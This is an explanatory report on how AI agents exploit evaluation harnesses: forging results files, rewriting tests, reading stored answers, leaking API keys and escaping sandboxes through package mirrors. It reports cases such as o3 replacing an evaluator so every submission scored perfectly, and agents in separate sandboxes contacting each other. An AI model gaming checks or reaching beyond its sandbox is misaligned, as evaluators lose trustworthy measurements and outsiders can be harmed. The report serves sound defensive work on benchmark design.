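# How AI agents turn evaluation harnesses, graders and tools to unintended uses

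## The parts of an evaluation harness and the access each one gives

An agent evaluation tests what an AI system can do when it has a computer to work with. The system is an agent, which is a language model that calls tools and reads their results in a loop until it stops. Evaluators give the agent a task, such as repairing a program or breaking into a practice machine, and software scores the attempt. Companies choose models partly by these scores, and governments use them to judge how dangerous a model's hacking skills have become.

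An evaluation harness is all the software that runs an evaluation: the task setup, the tools, the isolated environment the agent works in, the services that environment depends on, the scoring program and the logs. An agent needs access to some of this to do anything, but most harnesses give more access than the task requires. Agents have used the extra access to get points for work they had not done and to reach computers that were not part of the evaluation.

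### One evaluation from start to finish

In a hypothetical task, the agent works in a container, a walled-off part of a computer with its own files and programs. A second container, the target, runs a web application for a small library. A file on the target holds the flag, a secret random string that the agent must retrieve to show that it has broken in. The agent may also install software from a package mirror, an internal server that supplies packages so that the agent's container needs no internet connection. The containers and the rules around them form the sandbox, which limits the files, programs and networks the agent can reach.

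*Inspect*, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source framework for running evaluations, builds each evaluation from a dataset of tasks, a solver that produces an answer and a scorer that grades it. A harness of this kind first reads the task's record, which contains the instructions for the agent, the files to copy in, the limits on the run and the correct flag. It then starts the two containers, writes the flag into the target and connects the agent's container to the target and the mirror. The harness keeps its own copy of the flag, but the agent is supposed to look only for the one on the target.

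The harness then starts the loop by sending the model its instructions and the set of actions it may request, called the tool API. Here the tool API has two entries, one for running a command in the agent's container and one for submitting an answer. The model runs outside the container and returns text. The harness finds the request in that text, carries it out in the container and sends the output back to the model. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, an announcement from the UK AI Security Institute, presents this arrangement as a security feature because the harness stays outside the sandbox and initiates whatever happens inside. The harness does initiate each command, but a program that the agent has written and started can go on acting without further requests.

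Suppose the agent lacks a tool for examining web applications and decides to install one. Its container sends a request to the mirror, which returns a copy of the package if it has one. Many mirrors fetch missing packages from a public registry and keep them for later requests, so they have an internet connection even though the agent's container has none. The mirror is also a supporting service, which many sandboxes share, and it may be handling requests from hundreds of other runs at the same time.

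The agent uses its new tool to find a weakness in the library application, reads the file and submits the string. The grader, the part of the harness that determines whether an attempt passes, compares the string with the harness's copy. In the UK AI Security Institute's sample task of this type, the scorer passes any answer that contains the flag, and the agent gets three attempts. The harness logs the result with the transcript, a record of the agent's tool calls, their results and, where available, the agent's reasoning. It then deletes the containers. A model's behaviour varies between runs, so evaluators usually repeat the task and report how often the agent passed.

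Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the run ends. If an agent finishes by saying it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. The grader in the library task checks a string rather than the transcript or the outcome, and the evaluators infer from that string that a break-in took place.

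### What the task needs and what the parts permit

For each part of this harness, an evaluator can list what the library task requires beside what the part would let an agent do.

| Part | What the task needs | What the part technically permits |
|---|---|---|
| Tool API | Running ordinary commands in the agent's container; submitting an answer | Any command the agent's user account allows, including programs the agent writes itself |
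| Sandbox | A working directory, some computing time, a route to the target and the mirror | Use of every file, address and administrative interface that the configuration leaves open |
| Package mirror | Downloading a handful of packages | Requests for any package, plus whatever else the mirror's account settings allow, such as uploading or storing files |
| Target | Requests to the library application | After a successful break-in, everything the library machine can do, including its network connections |
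| Grader | Accepting one string and returning pass or fail | Credit for the right string, wherever the agent got it |
| Logs | No access at all | Nothing, if the harness writes them outside the sandbox; alteration or deletion, if it keeps them inside |

The right-hand column is longer, and agents misuse the extra access it lists. Evaluators grant some of that access by oversight. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Sandboxing* guide, Inspect blocks all network access from the container when the evaluator supplies no network configuration. But a test with a separate target needs a custom configuration, which replaces the automatic one and removes its network block. Unless the evaluator adds the block back, the container software uses its own default, which allows open access to the internet. An evaluator who has seen the simple version run safely could easily miss this.

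The target's row has a different cause. Designers of most software can hope that an intruder never takes over the machine, but in a hacking test that is the agent's task. An agent that succeeds can reach whatever the library machine can reach, so carefully restricting the agent's container does little if the evaluator leaves the target on an open network.

The grader passes an agent that submits the right string, however the agent got it. The agent can break into the library machine, find the string in a task folder that someone copied into its container by mistake, or find it in a solution published after an earlier use of the same task. Generating a new flag for every run would make the published string useless, but it wouldn't stop the agent from finding the flag in the folder.

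### Skill and access

A score from this harness therefore depends on both the agent's skill and its access. Skill is what the agent can accomplish with given means, in this case whether it can find and use a weakness in a web application. Access is what the agent is technically able to reach or do in the harness. Two evaluators might give the same agent a hundred tasks like the library one, but the first removes the task folders from the agent's container and the second leaves them there, flags included. If the agent passes 30 tasks in the first test and 95 in the second, the extra 65 passes are due to its access to the folders.

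It is a mistake to treat a benchmark score as evidence that the harness contained the agent. Siddik (2026) observes in *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* that a score describes performance under fixed conditions, not containment. Siddik adds that capability evaluations tend to treat the tools, network routes and privileges that made a success possible as background detail. An agent can score badly on a hundred targets while having unrestricted internet access throughout.

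The two quantities are especially hard to separate in tests of hacking, because these tests measure the ability to find openings that designers overlooked. In *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026) argue that cheating and competence express the same capability in such tests, and that breaking the test environment may be easier than solving the task. For example, if evaluators test a carefully vetted cryptographic library on an average Linux system, the agent may escape its container before it finds a subtle flaw in the library. They conclude that the environment must be more secure than the target. That standard is hard to meet, because testing an agent against the best-defended software in the world would require a harness with even better defenses.

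It also follows that the right-hand column of the table is never final, because the configuration sets only the access an agent starts with. An agent skilled enough to find an unknown flaw in the mirror or the container software will end the run with more access.

### Why one opening serves many purposes

Access rules specify which resources and operations an agent may use, but rarely for what purpose. An evaluator may open a route to a package mirror so that the agent can install software, but the rule in the network filter contains only an address and does not limit what the agent does there. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) describes two forms of access-policy misuse: reaching destinations the task does not require, and using a permitted service for operations the task does not need. A list of allowed destinations can stop the first form but not the second,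 because the second involves only destinations on the list.

An agent that learns to break the library application can pass one task, but a weakness in how the harness collects or compares answers may let it pass all hundred, because they share a grader. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, in which a single nine-line file was enough to pass almost every task. The harness relied on test results from a container that the submitted code could alter. Access to stored answers can also compromise every task at once. In a fictional benchmark that Abdelnabi and colleagues use as an illustration, the agent gets from its container to the host machine, where the answers to all the challenges are stored, and reports every vulnerability correctly without analysing any program.

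A supporting service, such as a package mirror, can also link separate runs. Two sandboxes with no direct connection to each other may both connect to the mirror. If the mirror lets users store files, one run can leave a file there and another can pick it up. The sandbox's designers may have looked for routes between containers and found none because they thought of the mirror only as a source of packages.

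Giving an agent more access than it needs does not always lead to misuse. Wang and colleagues note that an unneeded internet connection may not harm a benchmark if nothing online is useful to the agent. They are concerned that flaws that are minor alone can combine to make a general method of cheating easy. It is therefore risky to review the parts of a harness one at a time and dismiss each small excess of access as harmless.

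### Three outcomes

An agent that uses a harness in ways its designers didn't intend can get a score it didn't earn, gain access outside the sandbox, or pass information between runs. These outcomes can occur separately, and they do different kinds of damage.

An unearned score is a pass for an attempt that did not do the work. An agent gets one through reward hacking, a machine learning term for getting a passing score in a way the task's designers did not intend. It can do this without breaching the sandbox, as the agent that reads the flag from a leftover folder in its container does. This harms whoever relies on the result, because they will believe the agent is more capable than the test has shown.

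An agent reaches beyond the sandbox when it gets to a file, machine or network that the sandbox should have kept from it. It may still earn its score legitimately. For example, an agent could break into the library machine as instructed, discover that the machine has an internet connection, and go on to enter the systems of people unconnected with the evaluation. The harm then falls on outsiders, as it did in July 2026, when agents whose sandboxes had no direct internet access got out through what OpenAI (2026) described as a previously unknown flaw in its package mirror.

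Contact between runs is the exchange of information between runs that the evaluators meant to keep separate. Fifty runs of the library task count as fifty measurements only if they are independent. If the seventh run leaves notes that the remaining forty-three read, the pass rate no longer estimates what one agent can do alone. Agents in contact can also share a way around the grader or out of the sandbox, so only one of them has to find it. Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes were in touch with one another in the July case.

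### Least privilege and privilege separation

The ideas that evaluators now apply to these problems come from computer security. In 1975, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* listed design principles for computers with many users. One was least privilege, which means that each part of a system gets only the access its job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder, who wrote the paper, valued this principle mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to investigate when a privilege is misused.

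A second principle on the list, least common mechanism, applies almost word for word to package mirrors. Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to minimize the mechanisms that all users share and depend on, because each one is a potential path for information between users.

For the library task, least privilege would mean a mirror account that can only download approved packages. The target would be connected only to the agent's container. That container would hold no task folder, and the logs would go somewhere the agent cannot write to.

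Privilege separation builds on the same rule. It splits a system into parts with different access, so that taking over one does not give control of the rest. (The 1975 list uses "separation of privilege" for a different idea, a lock that takes two keys.) Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, showed how to do this in OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers. They divided the program into a small privileged process, the monitor, and an unprivileged process that handles all network traffic. When the unprivileged process needs a privileged operation, it sends a request to the monitor, which checks whether the request is allowed at that stage of the login. The monitor holds the secret key that proves the computer's identity. It returns signatures made with the key but never the key itself, so an intruder who takes over the unprivileged process does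 not get the key.

A grader can be isolated from the agent in the same way. It keeps its own copy of the flag, takes in a string and returns a pass or a fail, so complete control of its own container gives the agent no access to that copy. Graders that must run the agent's code to judge it are harder to isolate, because the code then runs inside the grading environment.

Neither principle removes all the excess. An agent that needs packages needs some route to a mirror. A download-only account stops the agent from storing files on the mirror, but the agent can still reach a large, complicated program that has an internet connection and may have undiscovered flaws.

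## How graders come to accept work that was never done

The library task's grader compares two strings, but most coding benchmarks have to run the code they grade. If the task is to repair a calendar program that gets leap years wrong, the harness runs the repaired program and checks its output. One test might check whether the program returns 29 for the number of days in February 2028. The agent wrote part of the program being tested, and in many benchmarks it also controlled the container where the test runs.

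Houlamy and colleagues collected the published attacks on such graders and sorted them into six classes. The attacks in each class exploit a false assumption made by the benchmark's designers. An attack can belong to more than one class.

### Six assumptions that can fail

Designers assume that the agent cannot see the answers. An agent that finds the number 29 in a test file can make the program return 29 for that question without fixing the leap-year fault. Houlamy and colleagues call this kind of exposure disclosure of evaluation information, a term that also covers hidden tests and acceptance conditions. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from an independent evaluator of AI models, describes a run in which OpenAI's o3 model had to write a fast program for a graphics chip and instead returned the correct result that the scoring software had already calculated.

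An agent that can edit the tests can pass them without solving the task. It could change the 29 to 28, and the faulty calendar program would pass. This class is called tampering with acceptance checks, and it exploits the assumption that the tests, and the tools that run them, are still the ones the designers supplied when grading begins. In another run that METR describes, o3 replaced the evaluator for a set of programming-contest problems with one that gave every submission a perfect score.

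Sometimes a grader records a pass even though the tests are intact and the program fails them. Graders often read the outcome from a log or a results file, which designers assume is accurate. An agent that can write to the file can forge the result. Wang and colleagues found that FrontierSWE, a benchmark of long programming projects, takes its score from a file in a folder that the agent can write to before the tests start.

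Benchmarks usually run several tests on the same work, and designers assume that one test cannot affect the next. But when tests share a container, files and processes left over from one can change the next, which Houlamy and colleagues call cross-case interference. They found an instance in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. One task asks for a program that runs as both Python and C. The harness tests the Python side first, and that code can overwrite the C side with a program that just prints the expected answer.

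The grader must also read whatever the agent's program returns, and its designers assume that reading is safe. Malicious evidence is output that exploits the software that reads it. Houlamy and colleagues found a grader with this weakness while adapting existing tasks to SplitBench, their grading framework. One of their graders reserved memory based on a number in the submission, so a huge number could exhaust the host machine's memory. That fault would disrupt the evaluation without earning a pass. A grader that runs part of the agent's answer as code is more vulnerable, because the agent can then alter the verdict.

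The remaining class is access-policy misuse, which happens when designers wrongly assume that the agent will use a connection only for its intended purpose. Agents on the software-repair benchmark SWE-bench Verified used package managers to install newer versions of the code they were supposed to fix, according to *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a study by Hamin and Edelman for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

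Existing frameworks differ in which of these six classes they prevent, but even a harness that prevented all of them could accept worthless work if its tests checked too little. Houlamy and colleagues exclude weak tests from their scheme because they consider them the task writer's responsibility. Weak tests also matter in evaluations of hacking ability. On one internal benchmark, agents were supposed to exploit a particular vulnerability in a server, but Hamin and Edelman found that some had instead crashed the server with a generic denial-of-service attack, and the grader had passed them.

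Hamin and Edelman count the crash as cheating even if no rule forbade it and the agent thought it a fair solution. NIST, the US standards agency that houses their center, explains that the validity of a measurement depends on what the evaluator intended, regardless of what the model understood. A score that agents can raise by crashing servers doesn't measure skill at exploiting vulnerabilities. It also favors models that take the shortcut over models that follow the intended route.

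### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Researchers were finding these faults by hand before anyone automated the search. In 2025 Yuxuan Zhu, Daniel Kang and colleagues published the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which sets two requirements for a benchmark. Task validity means an agent can solve a task if, and only if, it has the skill the task is supposed to test. Outcome validity means an agent passes only if it has completed the task. According to Wang and colleagues, the manual inspections behind the checklist found performance overestimated by up to 100%.

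Some faults give an agent credit for missing or wrong work even when it doesn't try to cheat. In the talk *AI Agent Benchmarks Are Broken*, Kang described an agent that did nothing and still outscored OpenAI's o3-mini on TAU-bench, which tests customer-service agents. Kang also reported that 31% of Sakana AI's graphics-chip programs that a grader had marked correct were wrong. Other faults let an agent tamper with the tests. In a newsletter post of the same name, Kang pointed out that SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, did not store its test files securely, so an agent could overwrite them and pass every test.

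Faulty graders can also reject correct work. Kang's post describes a grader that looked for an element no longer on a website, and so failed agents that had done the task correctly. A benchmark can therefore give some agents too much credit and others too little, so subtracting a fixed amount from every score would not correct the results.

A person has to repeat a checklist for every new benchmark and every revision. In 2026 a team at the University of California, Berkeley, tried to have an AI agent do this instead.

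### The Berkeley audits

Hao Wang, Hanchen Li, Qiuyang Mang, Alvin Cheung, Koushik Sen and Dawn Song reviewed past incidents of reward hacking, identified eight recurring flaws in benchmark design, and built an auditor called BenchJack to look for them. BenchJack combines a coding agent (Anthropic's Claude Code in these experiments) with software that leads it through an audit. It tries to get the highest possible score on a benchmark without doing any of the tasks.

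It starts by reading the benchmark's source code to find where the grader handles data that an agent controls. Then it checks the design against the eight flaws, with help from conventional code-analysis tools, and records where each problem is and how severe it looks. Finally it writes an exploit, a program that uses the flaws to pass tasks, and runs the benchmark. It looks at which tasks failed, revises the exploit and tries again. The team chose the score as the target because a high score for no work is easy to check, while a suspected flaw is hard to confirm by argument.

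The exploits had to work under conditions meant to resemble an ordinary evaluation. BenchJack had to start the benchmark in the official way, with the standard agent software or a minimal version of it, and could not alter the benchmark beforehand. An exploit could use only information a model could observe and actions it could take during a run.

The first results, covering eight benchmarks, appeared in a blog post in April 2026. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) gives the scores as 100% on five of them, roughly 100% on a sixth, about 98% on GAIA, a test of general-purpose assistants, and 73% on OSWorld, a test of desktop computing. The paper followed in May, with near-perfect scores on nine of ten benchmarks. At least three of the ten were new, since the paper does not include GAIA. It does include OSWorld, and by then the team had an exploit that passed all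 of OSWorld's tasks.

The table below gives the paper's counts. The last column comes from a second audit, which the team ran after patching the flaws.

| Benchmark and subject | Main weakness | Passed without solving | Passed after patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE (long programming projects) | The agent can write the results file | 17 of 17 (100%) | 17 of 17 (100%) |
| OSWorld (desktop computing) | The grader trusts data from the agent's machine, and runs some of it as code | 369 of 369 (100%) | 29 of 369 (8%) |
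| SWE-bench Pro (software repair) | Submitted code can replace the program that reads the test results | 731 of 731 (100%) | 171 of 731 (23%) |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | Submitted code can change the reported test results | 500 of 500 (100%) | 400 of 500 (80%) |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | The tests depend on tools that the agent can replace | 241 of 241 (100%) | 228 of 241 (95%) |
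| WebArena (web navigation) | The agent's browser can open the stored answers | 812 of 812 (100%) | 52 of 812 (6%) |
| NetArena (network management) | The grader runs the agent's code inside its own process | 5,000 of 5,030 (99%) | 3,487 of 5,030 (69%) |
| MLE-bench (machine-learning competitions) | An agent can work out the answers from public data | 74 of 75 (99%) | 74 of 75 (99%) |
| SkillsBench (coding skills) | The agent can replace the programs that run the tests | 79 of 88 (90%) | 79 of 88 (90%) |
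| AgentBench (mixed tasks) | The grader runs part of the agent's answer as code | 300 of 903 (33%) | 135 of 903 (15%) |

Wang and colleagues list Terminal-Bench with 89 tasks in their overview but 241 in their detailed results. They also write that only AgentBench fell below 90%, although another benchmark's score of 79 out of 88 is 89.8%. Neither discrepancy changes the overall result. AgentBench scored lowest because it combines several types of task with different graders, and the exploit worked on only one type, where it passed all 300 tasks.

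BenchJack found 219 flaws across the ten benchmarks. Three of the eight groups closely match classes that Houlamy and colleagues use: answers within the agent's reach, results that the grader accepts without checking, and needless permissions such as administrator rights. Two more concern the environment, where the agent and grader share one container or the grader runs the agent's text as code. Another two are forms of weak grading. Some graders search for a short string anywhere in the answer, so a long enough answer will contain it by chance, and others skip a check altogether. The last group affects benchmarks judged by a language model, because an agent can put instructions to the judge in its answer.

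Most of the flaws affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark, and the second type accounts for the high scores.

The team also published a checklist of 30 questions. One easy check it recommends is to run an agent that submits only empty answers and to treat any task on which the agent scores above zero as faulty.

### A possible pass and an actual one

A score of 100% in the Berkeley audits means that an agent could have passed every task without solving it. It is not evidence that any model on a public leaderboard did so. BenchJack had the benchmark's source code and an explicit goal of cheating, and a model in an ordinary evaluation is unlikely to have both. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they do not show frontier models using these exploits in normal runs, and that some of the exploits might be hard for models to construct.

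The WebArena result in particular overstates what an agent could do by itself. The team replaced the model with a simple program that sent prepared replies, to run the exploits cheaply. WebArena uses a language model to judge some answers, and the program also received the questions meant for that judge and approved its own work. A real agent could do that only if the evaluators had connected the judge to the same model. The other ways to pass WebArena, such as opening the stored answers in the agent's browser, did not depend on this.

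Someone has to examine a model's runs to find out whether it cheated. The developers of the coding model IQuest-Coder-V1 claimed a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, but the model had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the official fixes in the project's history. Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* describes a plan to have an AI judge review every passing run in a submission and to let submitters contest its findings. The loophole the maintainers see most often is agents finding solutions on the internet, which doesn't require attacking the grader.

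Agents sometimes cheat without being told to, at rates that vary greatly between tests, so the audits describe more than a theoretical risk. But a flawed benchmark may still rank models in roughly the right order. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and released corrected versions. Across 19 agents, scores rose by up to 12 percentage points, but the ranking hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.958 between the old and new orders. The defects include overly detailed instructions and outside software that changes after release, which probably affect most agents similarly. But an agent that exploits a loophole can overtake one that doesn't, so this result offers only limited reassurance about the flaws that BenchJack found.

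### Patching the benchmarks

The Berkeley team also tested whether the benchmarks could be repaired. They gave a second coding agent the list of flaws and the working exploit for each benchmark, and told it to patch the code. The patches stopped almost all the original exploits. BenchJack then audited the patched benchmarks for new exploits, and the last column of the table shows the results. The rate fell by more than half on only four of the ten benchmarks: AgentBench, OSWorld, SWE-bench Pro and WebArena.

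A sensible patch to Terminal-Bench failed to stop an agent from forging test results. The harness runs its tests in the agent's container, where the agent has administrator rights. The patch put a secret random code before and after the test output so that the agent could not pass off other text as a result. But the program that produced the output was in the same container, so the agent could replace it, and the grader then received a forged result between genuine codes.

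The two SWE-bench variants are comparable because both involve software repair and BenchJack passed 100% of the tasks on each before they were patched. The patches to SWE-bench Verified checked the format of the results more strictly and rejected submissions containing certain types of file, but BenchJack found another way to run code during the tests and still passed 80% of the tasks. The more extensive patches to SWE-bench Pro moved the results parser out of the container, made the folder with the harness's own files read-only during the tests and cut off network access. BenchJack's pass rate there dropped to 23%, with no passes on the 465 tasks in languages other than Python.

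Wang and colleagues conclude from such cases that the best predictor of whether a patch will hold is where the grader gets its information. A patch can fix the flaw if the information comes from a process, container or user account that the agent does not control, but if it comes from the agent's own environment, the agent can replace or work around the patch too. They describe flaws of the second kind as "design choices to be undone", and for FrontierSWE they recommend grading in a separate container and hiding the tests from the agent. Wang told Buntz that older methods of software development had an explicit stage for this kind of design work, and that many agent benchmarks skip it.

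A coding agent in a simple two-agent setup wrote the patches. An experienced engineer might have done better on some benchmarks, which is a reason for caution about the exact percentages. The conclusion is less affected, because no engineer can secure a grader while the agent still controls the programs the grader relies on.

Repeated patching worked well on benchmarks with sounder designs. The team ran three rounds of patching and auditing on the four benchmarks that had improved most. All four ended below 10%, and OSWorld and WebArena reached zero, meaning that BenchJack could no longer find a working exploit in them. A more capable auditor might still find one.

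MLE-bench is an exception to this pattern. Its patches removed the private answers from the agent's container and left grading to the host machine, as the team recommends, but the second audit still passed 74 of 75 competitions. The benchmark takes its test questions from old competitions on Kaggle, a data-science website, and anyone can download the original data with the answers included. The test records kept their original identification numbers, so an agent with an internet connection could match them to the public files. Wang and colleagues write that fixing this would require a private test set whose records nobody can trace to the published data.

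## How public benchmarks arrange the agent, the target and the grader

In the Berkeley audits, patches held when the grader took its information from somewhere the agent did not control. Designers settle much of this before they write any tasks, when they choose which machines will run the agent, run its finished work and store the expected answers. These choices differ considerably among public benchmarks. Coding benchmarks differ mainly in where the tests run. Cyber benchmarks also need somewhere to host a vulnerable target, and a proof of a break-in that the agent can't get by easier means.

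### Where coding benchmarks run the tests

In Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's framework, scorers run on the host machine, outside the agent's sandbox. A scorer that only compares strings doesn't need to use the sandbox. But suppose an agent reports that it has repaired the calendar program that got leap years wrong. To test the repair, the scorer has to run the program, and Houlamy and colleagues report that Inspect scorers typically run such code in the sandbox where the agent worked. The agent can't alter the scorer from there, but it has had the chance to alter the tools and files that the test depends on.

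The SWE-bench harness starts from a fresh container instead. It applies only the agent's patch, a list of code changes, to a clean copy of the project. Nothing else the agent installed or left running carries over. The harness then determines the result from the test log, which the patched code can also write to. The harness's developers mention in a code comment that a patch can print lines that look like passed tests. According to Houlamy and colleagues, the harness catches this only if the test command also ends with an error. As Wang and colleagues explain, the harness restores the official test files but leaves any new files the patch added, which is why the nine-line file in their audit survived.

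METR's Task Standard and SWE-Lancer both grade in the environment where the agent worked. The Task Standard, a common format for agent tasks, runs its scoring code under a different user account, so file permissions protect the scorer as long as the agent has no administrator rights. SWE-Lancer simply reuses the agent's machine, and Houlamy and colleagues judge that it fails to prevent four of their six classes of weakness.

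Harbor, a framework from the team behind Terminal-Bench, now offers three arrangements. In the original one, described in Harbor's *Overview*, the agent works in an environment and then the verifier, Harbor's name for the grader, works in the same environment. Harbor copies the tests into the container for grading, according to Harbor's *Reward Kit*. The agent therefore can't look up the expected 29 while it works on the calendar. An older task format made it easy for authors to build the tests into the container by mistake, and Harbor's *Differences from Terminal-Bench* lists preventing this among the new format's improvements. The agent can still prepare for the tests, for example by replacing a tool they will use. The test script then writes the score to a file in the container.

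Task authors can reduce the risk by running the agent and the verifier as different operating-system users, but Harbor makes this optional. Houlamy and colleagues judge that the shared container, as Terminal-Bench 2.0 used it, does not prevent five of the six classes.

In May 2026 Harbor (2026) announced a second arrangement, in which the verifier runs in its own sandbox. Harbor copies over only the files that the task's author lists, so running programs and replaced tools do not carry over. Task authors have to opt in. DeepSWE v1.1, a benchmark of long engineering tasks, has opted in, but its verifier applies the agent's patch before running the tests, so any file the patch adds is still present during the tests.

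The third and newest arrangement uses the Rewardkit Worker, which Harbor's developers proposed in October 2026 after an audit of Terminal-Bench's verifiers. Reward Kit is Harbor's package for writing checks, and the Worker lets a check run submitted code as an unprivileged user inside the verifier's container. In the calendar example, the check would have the Worker run the program for February 2028, and the check itself would compare the output with 29, so the submitted code would no longer report its own result.

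The 29 is still in the same container, though, in a file the unprivileged user has no permission to read. Houlamy and colleagues point out that this design relies on the task's container image and the kernel, the core of the operating system, to enforce that permission. They list other limits. Each author decides whether to use the Worker and for what. A check that relies on a program's exit code, the number it returns to signal success or failure, is still easy to fool because the program sets the number. The test cases also share one container, and the Worker limits only running time and output size. The design is an improvement on letting the program grade its own output, but it depends on careful authors.

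Terminal-Bench has begun to adopt the Worker. Its run instructions now use version 4.0.0 (Terminal-Bench), so findings about version 2.0 apply to a design that its maintainers have since revised several times.

### Keys and network settings

The choice of agent software affects what an agent can access as much as the choice of grader does. Most agents that work with Harbor, such as Claude Code and Codex, run inside the task container because this lets them bring their own tools. They call the model from there, and the examples in Harbor's documentation give them the model's API key as an environment variable. An agent that can run commands in the container can probably read the key. Terminus-2, Harbor's own reference agent, avoids exposing the key by running its logic in a separate process outside the container.

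A leaked key can lead to more than a bill for extra model calls. Houlamy and colleagues note that model providers also offer file storage and web search through the same service, so an agent with a key could leave files for a later run or search for answers. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* describes a stricter rule on Hawk, METR's platform for Inspect evaluations. A trusted process outside the sandbox makes every model call, and Hawk rejects any configuration that contains a provider's key.

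Harbor and Hawk also control network access differently. Harbor's *Network Policy* offers full access, no access or a list of permitted hosts. Task authors can set this separately for the environment, the agent's run and the verifier's run, so they can install an agent over an open connection and then cut the connection. If the sandbox provider can't enforce the setting, Harbor refuses to run the task. The documentation does not give the default setting. On Hawk, a sandbox can by default reach only its sibling containers and an internal address service, and METR requires cyber evaluations to start from this default.

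### Computer use

Copying files to a clean container doesn't help much when the result isn't a file. Houlamy and colleagues make this point about OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, where the result is often the state of a running system. For example, an agent might have to change a setting in an open application. The grader then has to inspect the machine the agent used, and OSWorld's original grader treated what it read there as reliable.

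Repeated patching blocked every exploit that BenchJack had found in OSWorld and in WebArena, the web benchmark. So a grader can apparently inspect a machine that the agent has used without letting the agent determine its own score, but it has to treat everything it reads there as something the agent could have altered.

### Targets and proofs in cyber benchmarks

A hacking task doesn't leave a working program behind as a coding task does, so the harness needs other evidence that the agent broke in. Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level challenges, uses the same capture-the-flag format as the library task. According to *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), such challenges usually involve artificial vulnerabilities planted in fairly small programs. This makes them convenient to run but somewhat remote from real software.

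In CyberGym, the agent has to write an input that triggers a given vulnerability. The benchmark uses 1,507 historical vulnerabilities from 188 real software projects. Inspect Evals' *CyberGym*, a version of the benchmark for Inspect, uses four containers. One is for the agent, and two hold the program as it was before and after its developers fixed the vulnerability. The fourth is a router that passes the agent's input to both versions over a private network that the agent's container is not connected to. The harness records separately whether the input works on the vulnerable version and whether it also affects the repaired one, which would mean the agent has found a fault that the repair missed.

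This layout avoids an error that Abdelnabi and colleagues illustrate with a fictional benchmark. In their example, an agent writes a testing program that crashes because of a bug in the testing program itself, and a grader that looks only for crashes credits the agent with a discovery. In the four-container version of CyberGym, a crash in the agent's own container earns no credit, because the harness runs the input on its own copies of the programs. The router deserves the most scrutiny, since both the agent and the scorer send it requests and it connects to both programs.

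Ordinary mistakes can also spoil results, even when nobody cheats. In April 2026 the maintainers of this version fixed a bug that had made the harness test the wrong input, and they declared all earlier results invalid.

The documentation does not specify whether the agent's container can reach the internet. This matters a great deal for historical vulnerabilities, because their descriptions and fixes are public. Abdelnabi and colleagues warn that an agent with access to vulnerability databases and online write-ups may be looking up an answer when it appears to be working one out.

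### ExploitGym

ExploitGym goes a step beyond CyberGym by giving the agent a known vulnerability and an input that triggers it, which the agent has to develop into a working exploit, an attack that runs code with privileges the attacker should not have. Of its 898 tasks, 520 concern ordinary programs, 185 concern V8, which runs JavaScript in Chrome and related browsers, and 193 concern the Linux kernel. The agent gets the source code and a compiled copy to study in its own container. The copy it has to exploit runs in a second container or, for kernel tasks, in a virtual machine, which imitates a whole computer with its own kernel. If the agent crashes this target, it can request a reset from a control server.

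The harness generates a new flag for each target and stores it where an attacker could read it only with privileges it shouldn't have. Much of the design closes off easier ways to get the flag. The team removed functions from the V8 test program that would have let any script read files directly. It also left out programs that already give untrusted scripts access to the system, since an agent could pass tasks built on them without attacking anything. In the kernel tasks, the flag is on a device that a process can't open with the limited administrator rights available inside the sandbox.

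A flag proves only that the agent broke in somehow. Real software often has several flaws, and the benchmark is meant to test whether an agent can exploit a specific one. An attempt must also pass a review by other AI agents, which read the full record of the run and the files it produced to decide whether the attempt used the intended vulnerability. They also reject attempts that reproduce a known public exploit.

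This second check widens the gap between Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Mythos Preview captured 226 flags and GPT-5.5 captured 210, a difference of about 8%. After the judges excluded break-ins by other routes, the counts were 157 and 120, a difference of about 31%. In the excluded cases, the agents had usually come across a nearby flaw that was easier to use. More rarely, they decided that the given vulnerability was useless and looked for another. Wang, Schiller and colleagues reasonably regard this as an important sign of capability, though it isn't the capability the benchmark was designed to measure.

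The judges seem reliable. On 58 runs labelled by human experts, the judge based on GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts on all 58. The judge based on Claude Opus 4.6 agreed on 56 and wrongly accepted the other two. Normally both judges assess each run, and people settle disagreements, which arose in 19 of 313 cases. Only the Claude judge assessed the runs that Anthropic carried out, including those of Mythos Preview, so Mythos Preview's 157 successes may include a few that the GPT-5.5 judge would have correctly rejected.

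ExploitGym uses a proxy that blocks the internet except for sites for installing ordinary software packages and, for V8, the tools needed to build it. Wang, Schiller and colleagues say they restricted access for security and because agents might search the web for solutions.

### The designs side by side

The table compares these designs. A dash means that none of the works named in this section gives that detail.

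| Design | Where the agent runs | Where submitted code is tested | Who holds the answers | Default network access | Credentials in reach | What is logged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect AI | Commands run in a sandbox; the loop runs on the host | Usually the agent's sandbox | The Inspect process on the host | None, unless a task supplies its own network configuration | Model key stays outside the sandbox | Transcript and score |
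| SWE-bench harness | Outside the harness, which receives a patch | A fresh container | The tests, in the grading container | – | – | Test output |
| METR Task Standard | A container | The same container, under another user | Scoring code in that container, behind file permissions | – | – | – |
| SWE-Lancer | One machine | The same machine | Test files that the agent could overwrite | – | – | – |
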